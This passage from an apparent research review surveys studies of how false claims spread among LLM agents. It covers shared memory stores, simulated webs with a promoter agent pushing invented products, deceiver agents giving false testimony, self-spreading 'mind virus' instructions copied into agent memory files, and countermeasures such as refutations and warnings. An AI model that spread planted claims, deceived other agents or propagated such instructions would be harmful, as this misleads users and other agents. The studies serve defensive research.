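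The one-in-nine threshold depends on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be used as a design rule. Fresh observations can be wrong, and agents that run on the same language model may get them wrong in the same way. Retrieval by similarity can make errors more likely, because four accusations that closely match the question can fill all three places even if most records about the window are true. But an agent that examines what it reads might side with the one record that gives evidence.

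### Whether models follow the count

The majority rule assumes that a language model believes what most of its records say. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how repetition affects four models by showing them news reports about invented people and asking whether the claims were true. Because the people don't exist, the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. These are the percentages of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

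| Model | One report | Three identical reports | The same, with a note that they share one source | Three reworded reports | The same, with a note that they are rewrites of one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 | 57 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 | 36 |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and telling them that the reports shared one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when it was told about the shared source. When it wasn't told, it accepted all the claims that came in three different wordings, which is how agents in conversation usually repeat things. A capable model may therefore discount copies if the record still shows where they came from, but rewriting a remark as a stored fact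 often removes that information.

Acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 when there were ten identical reports, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit. Acceptance also depended on the number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

Nothing contradicted the claims in these tests, whereas the majority rule concerns a store that holds both versions. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested such a conflict by giving models two identical tables of facts from one social media source and a contradictory table from a government source. The repetition could make models that normally preferred the government source switch sides. Prompting them to consider the sources' credibility reduced this effect, more so when one source repeated itself than when two different sources agreed.

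### A team with a logged store

The judges in these experiments read evidence that the researchers prepared. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the agents produce the records. In the live part of their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, six agents work for six rounds with one shared store. The scenario determines in advance which agent receives each document and when, and whether the document copies another. All the content is fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true.

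In each round, an agent sees its new documents and the shared records, then proposes one-sentence claims. It must cite its documents and name any shared record it relied on. A rule called the admission policy then decides whether each claim enters the store. From the next round on, other agents can read the accepted claims. The program logs every read and write. At the end, a separate agent called the consumer answers a question in at most ten words, using only the store.

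In one scenario, two agents receive conflicting news about the fictional county of Croften in round 2. One document says the county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and the other says it appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, another agent receives an official register document that confirms Kyle.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran 100 such configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. The same model played the agents and the consumer. The benchmark's main purpose is to compare admission policies, but the pooled results also show how the consumer's answer depended on what was in the store:

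| False records in the store | True record also there? | Questions asked | Consumer gave only the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | No | 22 | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

When the memory held one false record and nothing to contradict it, each of the four models asserted the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases. The prompt described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and instructed the consumer to use nothing else, so repeating the false record was consistent with its instructions. When the policy admitted no records, the consumer always declined to answer. An agent that could also search the web or consult its own notes might well adopt fewer false records.

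A competing true record gave the consumer substantial protection against a false one. In the 160 cases with both records, the consumer gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers 29% of the time. Qwen gave the false answer, alone or with the true one, in 60% of cases, Gemma in 43%, Llama in 33% and Claude in 16%. The protection weakened once three or more false records had built up beside a single true one, though the figure of 42% comes from only 24 questions.

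These results don't fit a strict majority rule. With two false records and one true one, the rule predicts the false answer every time, but the consumer never gave only the false answer. With three or more false records, it gave only the false answer less than half the time. There were few cases, and every case with both kinds of record came from scenarios like Croften, in which an official document later confirms the truth. If the stored claim mentioned that document, the consumer had a good reason to side with the minority.

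### With reading switched off

Li, Wang and colleagues then tested the loop directly. Using two of the four models, they ran 60 of the configurations twice under a policy that admits every claim. In one run, the agents read the shared store as usual. In the other, they could write to it but not read it, which breaks the loop between retrieval and writing. The consumer could read the store in both runs.

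| | Claude Opus 5, reading on | Claude Opus 5, reading off | Qwen3.5-9B, reading on | Qwen3.5-9B, reading off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Claims that named a shared record as their basis | 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False records written, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Runs that ended with a false record | 42% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Consumer gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

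Being able to read the store led Claude's agents to make about four times as many claims as they made without it, but had almost no effect on how many false records they wrote.

About 6% of the records Claude's agents wrote were false with reading on, compared with about 20% with reading off, which counts against the idea that any team that reads its own records will multiply its errors. The agents wrote more records with reading on, but most of the additional ones didn't confirm the truth either. Of the roughly 500 claims in the runs with reading, 119 asserted the true answer and 28 the false one. The other 70% or so asserted neither, including hedges, questions and side remarks. Claude's agents commented on what they read in the store, whereas the agents in the urn models can only copy.

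The result also shows that a falsehood can reach readers without the loop. In the benchmark, the false claims came from the documents, and in nearly all runs that contained one, the first had entered the store by the end of round 2. Because the policy admitted everything, one agent's claim was enough to expose every later reader, and further copies could not make the falsehood more available.

However, the experiment leaves out the conditions in which copies should matter most. A policy that counts supporters could reject a claim when one agent makes it and accept it once three agents repeat it. Reading the store would then help a falsehood get in by giving agents something to repeat. Li, Wang and colleagues say they haven't tested this. Crowding out also couldn't have much effect in stores this small, since Claude's held only about eight records at the end of a run. In Li, Yao and colleagues'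 experiment, by contrast, seven versions of one wrong answer and a single correction competed for five places.

The choice of model also matters. Across all 100 configurations under the same policy, Llama's agents proposed 735 false claims, compared with 81 for Gemma, 62 for Qwen and 56 for Claude. Most of Llama's were restatements that cited no source. The loop is therefore most likely to multiply falsehoods in Llama, but Llama was not one of the two models run with reading switched off.

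In ordinary runs of the scenarios with conflicting documents, Llama's agents wrote 170 false records and 231 true ones, while Qwen's wrote 18 and 20. Llama's stores were more than ten times as large, but the false share was similar, at 42% compared with 47%. This looks more like a Pólya urn, which preserves the share on average, than a store in which false records reliably take over. But the totals could include runs whose records were almost all true or almost all false, and the models may also differ in how readily they believed the original documents.

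The additional copies also didn't make Llama's consumer much more likely to give a false answer. Over all 100 configurations, it answered falsely 47% of the time, compared with 45% for Qwen's. This comparison is rough because the two consumers ran on different models. A better test would run Llama's agents with reading on and off, give the consumer only a few retrieved records, and deliver the correction after the copies had built up. Stopping agents from publishing, in a network like the one Yu and colleagues simulate, would break the loop at writing rather than reading.

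## How false claims spread and outlive their source

In one part of a larger experiment on false claims, Yu and colleagues stopped agents from publishing. They measured how far a claim spread while one agent promoted it, and whether the other agents still believed it after the promoter stopped publishing. The experiment resembles a real case from 2026, in which paid services in China published many articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

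### One promoter and five other agents

Yu and colleagues wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan or an Amazon division called Project Bindweed. They tested each claim on a group of six agents running on the same model. One agent, the promoter, had instructions to argue for the claim whatever the others said. The other five had no instructions to favour either side. The simulated web started with real pages on related topics, none of which mentioned the invented thing.

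The promoter first posted one message and one article. Ten rounds of searching, messaging and publishing followed. Each search used the claim as the query and returned excerpts from the top three results. Each agent's private memory was a note of up to 300 words. Agents answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", and those that accepted the claim published an article. They were prompted to write a convincing post that stated the claim directly. Because this write-back was part of the design, the experiment can't measure how often agents would publish on their own initiative.

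The experiment covered ten models and three networks. In the fully connected network, every agent hears all the others. In the binary tree, the promoter is at the top and each agent hears only the agents directly above and below it. In the third, the agents form two communities, one of which includes the promoter. The table gives the percentage of the five agents that accepted a claim in the tenth round, averaged over the claims.

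| Model | Asked directly | Fully connected | Binary tree | Two communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 87.7 |
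| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

The models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked directly, with no web access, messages or memory. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%. The starting figures are low partly because Yu and colleagues had discarded candidate claims that a small model, Qwen3-4B, accepted without evidence. Larger models didn't reliably accept fewer claims. In the Qwen family, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 85.0% on average, and the 32-billion-parameter model accepted 94.5%.

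The four Qwen models accepted plausible claims more often than implausible ones, but they accepted most claims at every level of plausibility. They accepted 97.8% of highly plausible claims, 96.0% of moderately plausible ones, 83.9% of implausible ones and 82.4% of those that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible. The subject made a bigger difference, as the models accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of claims about mathematics.

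Accepting a false claim also affected what agents did later. For 260 of the claims, Yu and colleagues ended by asking each agent to recommend three items of the relevant kind, such as wristbands. The nonexistent item appeared in 15.3% of Claude Opus 5's answers and 75.8% of Qwen3-32B's.

The promoter's model seems to matter too. When the promoter and the five agents all ran on Claude Opus 5, the agents accepted 47.2% of claims in the fully connected network. When the promoter ran on the much smaller Qwen3-8B instead, they accepted only 10.0%. The same change lowered acceptance from 52.3% to 30.6% for agents on GPT-5.5 but raised it from 64.7% to 81.2% for agents on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough because the mixed groups saw only 100 of the claims, but it suggests that a strong model's resistance depends on how well the false article is written, or perhaps on how closely the article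 resembles the model's own writing.

### Networks with and without a shared web

For most models, the shape of the network made little difference to how many agents ended up accepting a claim. It had some effect on how quickly they accepted it. Among claims that some agents accepted only after the first round, the last Qwen agent to accept did so after 3.7 rounds on average in the two communities and 5.1 in the fully connected network. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents with more neighbours receive more conflicting messages, which delays acceptance.

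The network's shape probably mattered so little because all the agents searched the same web. An agent in the community without the promoter can find the promoter's article in its first search, before any neighbour has mentioned the claim.

Network shape mattered more in an earlier simulation without a shared web. Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) simulated networks of 100 or more GPT-4o-mini agents in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*. Each agent saw only its own posts and those of its friends. At each of 500 steps, one agent read these posts, wrote a new one and marked which of four rumours it believed. The rumours included a living dinosaur in Yellowstone and three ales a day as a cure for cancer.

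Rumours spread furthest in a "small-world" network, in which most links join close neighbours and a few reach across the network. At the peak, up to 50% of its agents believed a rumour. Rumours were least likely to spread widely in a network copied from Facebook, where agents had about 20 friends each instead of 4. Hu and colleagues think this is because agents with many friends see more varied information. But the Facebook network was also larger and more tightly clustered, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference was responsible. Spread also depended on where a rumour started, and all four rumours spread widely when they began with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often.

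These results are weak evidence about whether language models mistake repetition for evidence, because the prompts prescribed how agents should react to it. Each character had one of four attitudes to rumours, and one of these was to suspect rumours but "accept them once they appear frequently in posts", so an agent with that attitude produces an echo effect by following its instructions.

### Web, conversation and memory

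Yu and colleagues' prompts contain no such instruction, and they tested separately how much each source of information contributed. They reran the experiment with Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network, using every combination of web search, conversation and private memory:

| What the agents could use | Acceptance (%) |
|---|---|
| Private memory only | 6.6 |
| Conversation only | 27.5 |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8 |
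| Web only | 85.0 |
| Web and memory | 86.0 |
| Web and conversation | 88.2 |
| All three | 84.4 |

Claims spread mainly through the web. Agents with web access accepted at least 84% of claims, and agents without it accepted less than 30%.

The 6.6% acceptance rate for private memory alone is a limited test of memory's effect, because those agents received no messages or web pages and could remember only their own earlier answers. The rate is close to the 4.1% that the same model accepted when asked once. Adding memory to another channel is a fairer test. This raised acceptance by 1.0 point with the web and 2.3 points with conversation, but lowered it by 3.8 points when agents already had both. Memory added little where the web was available, because every agent searched again in every round and could reread the articles.

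Agents can also reach agreement without talking. In the web-only groups, all five agents accepted the same claim in 84.8% of cases, slightly more often than when they could also converse and remember (81.7%). They ran on the same model and searched with identical words, so they all read the same three excerpts and usually drew the same conclusion.

### When believers don't publish

Acceptance of the false claims hardly fell when believers stopped writing articles about them, which suggests that those articles did little to sustain the claims. Acceptance was 84.4% when agents published after accepting a claim and 83.1% when only the promoter published. It was 80.4% when agents could publish whether or not they accepted the claim, so that doubters wrote articles too.

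On its own, this result doesn't rule out an echo, because only one route for restatements was closed. The promoter still published a new article every round, and these could fill all three search results with versions of one agent's story. The other agents also kept repeating the claim in their messages.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B ten search results and asked for an answer straight away, with no other agents involved. When only one of the ten was an article by the promoter, Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of the claims. When five or more were, it accepted at least 98.0%. Repetition therefore had some effect, but a single article was enough for most claims. The believers' articles could add little because Qwen3-8B had usually accepted the claim already.

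An echo has more room to sway more cautious models, and two transcripts show how this could happen. An agent on Claude Sonnet 5 was uncertain about Project Bindweed in round 1 because only one source mentioned it. In round 2, it found two articles and wrote that "two independent sources now explicitly confirm" the division. Both must have come from the promoter's claim, since the original pages never mentioned Bindweed. The agent then published its own article, which cited the two sources as growing evidence. An agent on GPT-5.5 changed its answer about the Rowan wristband in the same way after its search returned three articles by other agents.

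Yu and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how common such mistakes are. The experiment in which believers never publish used only Qwen3-8B, and would be much more informative with Claude or GPT-5.5. Li, Wang and colleagues included a Claude model in their test with reading switched off and found little effect, but the stores in that test were small.

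Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, compared recycled articles with outside material of the same length. In each simulated community, two writers running on the same model produced articles about a disputed fact, such as whether a NASA briefing took place in Washington or Houston. Every round, each writer received six outside items with the false version and two with the correct one. After two rounds, Liu split each community into two branches. Writers in one branch also received their own previous articles, while writers in the other received extra outside items, three-quarters of which gave the false version.

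Three rounds later, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the recycling branch and 85 of 96 in the other. Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. Fewer articles endorsed the claim in the recycling branch (14, compared with 22). Recycling had a small effect, but there was little room for a larger one because most of the outside material was already false.

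The claim kept circulating even as endorsement fell. Writers often turned an assertion into a report of what others believed, such as "Most community posts place the event in Houston", and the next writer could copy the detail from that report. An agent that answers "uncertain" in Yu and colleagues' experiment might likewise pass a claim on to other agents, but the acceptance rate wouldn't capture this.

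### A reasonable inference from a poor record?

The agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment had little evidence about whether the Rowan wristband existed, and every page that mentioned it described it as real. Companies often release wristbands, and a person who read a short article about a new one would probably believe it. If 95% of such articles on the real web are accurate (an invented figure), a reader who believes them all will be right 95% of the time there but wrong every time in the experiment.

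Other evidence suggests that false memories do more harm when an agent has no competing information. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong details in an agent's memory and measured how often the agent then answered incorrectly. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when other records or stored images still supported the right answer. A true record next to a single false one had a similarly large protective effect in the shared stores of Li, Wang and colleagues.

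Yu and colleagues' agents could answer "uncertain", and some did. GPT-5.5 first gave that answer about the wristband, noting that the other pages concerned different products. Uncertainty is a better response than acceptance to one unsigned article, especially when the agent's own article will become evidence for others. But because all 540 claims were false, it's hard to say how much caution is right. A model that rejected everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score and be useless for learning about new products. A better test would mix the invented wristbands with real ones released after the model's training.

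Models also accepted impossible claims, which they can reject without finding a page that denies them. Yu and colleagues class a claim as impossible if it violates a definition, a fixed institutional rule or an established physical law. The Qwen models accepted none of these claims when asked directly, but they accepted 82.4% after the interaction. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57.9% of them in the fully connected network, slightly more than the 52.4% it accepted of merely implausible claims.

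However, the wording of the claims complicates this. One impossible claim is that a 2024 paper identified a number called Omega Prime as the largest prime. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, but a paper could still claim to have found one. An agent that answers "accept" might mean that the paper exists, or that its conclusion is true. One of the merely implausible claims has the same ambiguity. The claim is that an expedition catalogued a find from a 20,000-year-old layer as a working electronic computer, which the expedition could have done by mistake.

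Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Omega Prime by citing Euclid, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the ancient computer because people at that time had only stone tools. Both models used their own knowledge to judge an article that nothing else on the simulated web contradicted. The high acceptance rates suggest that the Qwen models often fail to do this, but how often depends on how many of the impossible claims merely report what somebody said. Yu and colleagues don't give that number. They also break down acceptance by plausibility only for the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, so the stronger models might have accepted mainly the plausible claims, for which the objection is most convincing.

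### After the promoter leaves

To test whether a claim outlives its source, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter from round 5 onwards. Its five articles stayed on the web, and the other agents kept their memories and continued publishing. By round 10, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility for both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B, for example, accepted 95.5% of the highly plausible claims at both times. In groups where the promoter stayed active, acceptance was at most 2.6 percentage points higher.

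A deployed system could well have this problem, since banning an account doesn't delete what other agents have already written. But the result doesn't show that the agents kept believing the claim without evidence. In round 10 they could still find the articles from round 5, along with newer ones, and no evidence against the claim had appeared. To test whether private memory alone can sustain a belief, an experimenter would also have to delete the articles when the promoter leaves. The channel test doesn't answer this, because the agents without web access had never seen the articles.

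In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims persist when agents have evidence for the truth. In each of their 120 stories, five agents try to work out where an object ended up. Each agent sees only some of the moves, but together they have enough information to find the answer. In one story, a turnip ends up in a green pantry, and two agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. In the honest version, every agent reports what it saw. In the deceptive version, Hannah falsely says the turnip ended up in a green bottle, while Lucas still tells the truth. The agents read one another's testimony and then discuss it publicly for three rounds.

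Across GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, most of the other four agents found the right location in 72.5% of honest runs, but in only 14.2% of runs with a deceiver. In about half of the failures with a deceiver, the agents agreed on the false location, and in the rest they reached no agreement. About 85% of the gap between honest and deceptive runs was already present after the agents read the testimony and before they discussed it. Discussion widened the gap, even though the second round was meant for cross-checking the evidence. Among the three agents that hadn't seen the last move, the share of statements endorsing the deceiver's testimony rose to 70.7%, while the share endorsing the honest witness's testimony fell slightly to 25.4%.

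Yan and colleagues then ran a test, using only GPT-5.5, in which the deceiver left before the discussion. The remaining four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 runs when it left without testifying, but in only 37 when it gave its false testimony first. In the last round, 273 honest agents still referred to that testimony, and 197 of them endorsed it. The claim persisted through the public record of testimony and discussion, which the agents could see throughout. These agents had no long-term memory store, so a claim can outlive its source without one.

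The objection about poor records applies here in a weaker form. In a third of the stories, the deceiver invents one more move after the real last one. A witness who saw the object put in the pantry can't rule out that somebody moved it later, so both accounts could be true, and it's reasonable to prefer the one that describes the later event. These lies did the most damage, while groups recovered best when the deceiver lied about when it had received an earlier message. The agents may therefore have reasoned sensibly from the testimony but trusted its source too much.

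Adding sceptical agents made the groups less likely to agree on a false claim, but no better at identifying the true one. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own to the discussion, agreement on the false location fell by 90%. The observers referred to both testimonies but rarely endorsed either. Agreement on the true location also fell, as more groups ended up undecided.

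### When a group corrects a misinformed member

In groups without a deceiver, an agent may be mistaken because it read something false. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using questions on common sense, general facts and moral judgement. Three agents, none instructed to deceive, debated each question for several turns after one, two or all three of them had read a passage supporting a wrong answer. The passages were among the most misleading available, because two other models had checked that they supported the wrong answer.

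A group of three can get the right answer despite one misinformed member without having corrected that member. Becker and colleagues therefore compared each debate with a vote among three copies of the same model that answered without communicating. The number of copies that had read the false passage was the same in the vote as in the debate.

With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions it was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. Debate helped when two or all three agents were misinformed, beating the vote by up to 24 points. The benefit was less consistent for Llama 3.3 70B than for the other two models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Even after debating, a fully misinformed group scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't read the misleading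 passage.

The misinformed agents disagreed with other agents more often than uninformed agents did, which gave them more chances to win someone over. When they disagreed, the other agent adopted their answer no more often than it adopted a dissenting answer from an uninformed agent. Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

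Majorities also usually failed to change a misinformed agent's mind. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. The others were usually outvoted, which is enough to get a single decision right. In a simulated town, though, an agent that loses the vote could keep its false record and repeat it the next day to someone who wasn't there.

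A vote also protects a group only if most of its members haven't seen the false information. Private memories can limit how many agents see it, because a passage that one agent reads stays with that agent until it tells another. This protection can be lost when agents search a shared web. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all five agents could find the promoter's article in the first round, so there was no majority unaware of the article to outvote the agents who believed it.

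### Corrections and warnings

Yu and colleagues tried two measures that applied from the start and two that began after the claim had spread and the promoter had left. All results are for Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network.

| Measure | Agents that accepted the claim (%) | Claims that all five accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7 | 76.3 |
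| "Official source" labels | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| One refutation article, from round 6 | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| Broadcast to every agent, from round 6 | 27.8 | 10.9 |

The labels had little chance of working because they went on the original background pages, which didn't mention the invented thing and so gave agents no direct reason to doubt it.

The refutation was more effective, even though there was only one for each claim and it had to compete with the supporting articles for three places in the search results. The refutations were also mild. Yu and colleagues had another model, Mistral Small 3.2, write them, and told it to explain why the supporting post didn't prove its claim without treating missing evidence as proof that the claim was false. Such an article still lowered acceptance by 27 points, which is further evidence that the agents had accepted many claims because they had seen nothing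 against them.

The broadcast told every agent that the platform had reviewed the claim and found it false. Unlike the refutation, it reached agents without a search, appeared to come from an authority and rejected the claim outright. Any of these differences could explain why it worked better. It also gave no evidence, so agents that dropped the claim were again trusting an unsupported statement. A mistaken notice might be just as effective at making agents drop a true claim.

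The reminder had only a small effect, but Becker and colleagues had more success with a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it caused no significant loss when the passage was true. It was more direct than Yu and colleagues' reminder, which asked agents to form their own judgement and assess information before relying on it. Becker and colleagues' agents could also use the advice more easily because they could fall back on common sense or general knowledge, whereas an agent that distrusts the only article about a new wristband has no other information about it.

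In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger effect for ideas that come with instructions to pass them on. Agents copied these ideas into their memory files, where they survived after the program erased the conversation. Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions almost stopped the spread. Such ideas are probably easier to recognise than an ordinary false claim, because few messages include instructions to copy them, while an article about the Rowan wristband looks like any other product page.

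## How opinions converge or divide in agent societies

An agent that reads a claim about a nonexistent wristband can accept it, reject it or stay uncertain. On many other questions, agents start with different opinions, and the interesting result is how far apart those opinions are after the agents talk. In some experiments, groups of agents moved towards one view, and in others they split into camps, with memory contributing to both outcomes.

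### Measuring how much agents agree

Suppose ten agents in Ana's town rate the claim that Ben broke the window, on a scale from −2 (certainly false) to +2 (certainly true). At the start, two agents choose each of the five ratings. The table compares this starting point with three invented outcomes. In the first, seven agents choose +1 and three choose +2. In the second, five choose −2 and five choose +2. In the third, eight choose −2 and two choose +2.

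| | Start | Agreement | Two camps | Majority and holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.49 | 0.48 | 2.11 | 1.69 |
| Variance | 2.22 | 0.23 | 4.44 | 2.84 |
| Agents with the leading view | 20% | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The mean shows which way the group leans, and the standard deviation shows how widely the ratings spread around it. The variance is the sum of the agents' squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of agents. At the start, the variance is (2×4 + 2×1 + 2×0 + 2×1 + 2×4)/9 = 2.22, and the standard deviation is its square root, 1.49. Belief homogenization lowers both figures, while a rise is often taken as a sign of polarization.

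The measures can give conflicting results. In the last column, the share of agents holding the leading view has risen from 20% to 80%, which looks like convergence, but the standard deviation has also risen because the two holdouts are as far from the majority as the scale allows.

These four figures also don't measure who talks to whom. In the outcome with two camps, the standard deviation is 2.11 whether agents talk only to their own camp or only to the other one. Researchers also compute a neighbour correlation, which compares each agent's belief with the beliefs of the agents it is connected to. It is +1 if everyone talks only to their own camp and −1 if everyone talks only to the other.

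Measures of polarization and of agreement between neighbours can lead to different conclusions about the same data. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) reports preliminary results from networks of people, AI agents or both. Groups of people alone became somewhat less polarized but ended with the lowest correlation between neighbours' opinions. Mixed groups ended with the least polarization and the most agreement between neighbours.

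### Ten agents converge on the facts

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first experiments to apply such measures to language models. Its ten agents ran on GPT-3.5, and each played a character with a name, age, occupation, political leaning and starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, the program picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet, and the other read it and gave its own view, which a second language model converted into a rating from −2 to +2.

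The 15 topics ranged from whether global warming is a conspiracy to whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, and all had an accepted answer. In some runs the agents discussed the accepted claim, and in others its opposite. Each agent had either cumulative memory, a growing list of every tweet it had written or read, or reflective memory, a compact summary that the program revised after each exchange.

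Some agents also had instructions to show confirmation bias. The strong version told them to believe only information that supported their views and to dismiss the rest. The agents started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49, as in the window example, and ended with these averages:

| Claim discussed | Confirmation bias | Mean, cumulative | Standard deviation, cumulative | Mean, reflective | Standard deviation, reflective |
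|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 | −1.37 | 0.75 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | −1.07 | 1.04 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.85 | 1.33 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 | −0.09 | 1.65 |

Without the instructions, the agents' opinions became much more alike. The agents mostly rejected the false claims and leaned towards accepting the true ones, so this belief homogenization wasn't the spread of a shared error.

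Conversation probably didn't cause much of the agents' shift towards the facts either. When Chuang and colleagues asked the same characters for ten opinions each without letting them talk, the answers also moved towards the facts. In another test, all ten agents started at +2, certain that global warming is a hoax, and ended at −1.3. They would have stayed at +2 if they had simply reinforced one another. The shift came from the model prior, which is what a model tends to say about a question when it has no messages and no memory.

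When ten agents agree for this reason, they still express only one model's opinion, which happened to be right. The same process would produce a shared error on a topic where the model's prior is wrong. The prior also had a weaker effect in one direction. When all ten agents started certain that warming was not real and discussed the claim that it is, they moved only from −2 to −1.2.

Reflective memory left more variety of opinion than cumulative memory in all six comparisons, though most of the differences are small relative to the uncertainty. This may be because a summary keeps the character's original opinion more prominent than a long list of tweets does. Every group had some memory, so the comparison can't show the effect of having memory at all.

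The strong confirmation bias kept opinions apart, and on true claims it left them slightly further apart than they started. These agents were partly following their instructions, like the characters in Hu and colleagues' rumour networks.

### A convention from five remembered games

Facts pull agents towards an answer that the model already favours. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used a naming game to find out what agents do when no answer is better than another. The program repeatedly picks two of 24 agents, and each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five games, including both players' choices and the score. The prompt doesn't mention the larger group.

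Each group settled on one letter, even with ten to choose from. For three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many games as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

Memory drives this process because it is the only way one game can affect the next. It also made some letters win more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the letters Q and M:

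1. In its first game, an agent has no memory. It picks M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss.
2. In its second game, it almost always keeps a letter that matched and almost always switches after a mismatch. Averaged over the possible first games, it picks M 48.7% of the time, so there is still no clear preference.
3. In its third game, the preference appears. Consider an agent that played Q against M and then M against Q. It now picks M 54.9% of the time. An agent with the mirror image of that history should therefore pick Q 54.9% of the time, but it picks Q only 15.2% of the time.

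In its third game, the agent picks M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight most likely histories. As more agents play M, more of them remember succeeding with it, and M's advantage grows. Testing single agents with empty memories would not have revealed this.

Once a convention is established, every agent remembers only successes with it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this makes the convention by adding agents that always played the other letter. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 70B groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

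This is conformity in the sense of the earlier tests rather than an echo effect, because letters are neither true nor false and the game rewards agreement. Still, agents can reach a shared position because of how a model processes its memories, without any argument for that position.

### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", using GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing either word given each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups, including groups far too large to run with live models. For smaller groups, the simulations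 closely matched games played by the models themselves.

Interaction between agents could amplify a preference that single agents already had, create one where they had none, or overturn one. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, yet QwQ groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his".

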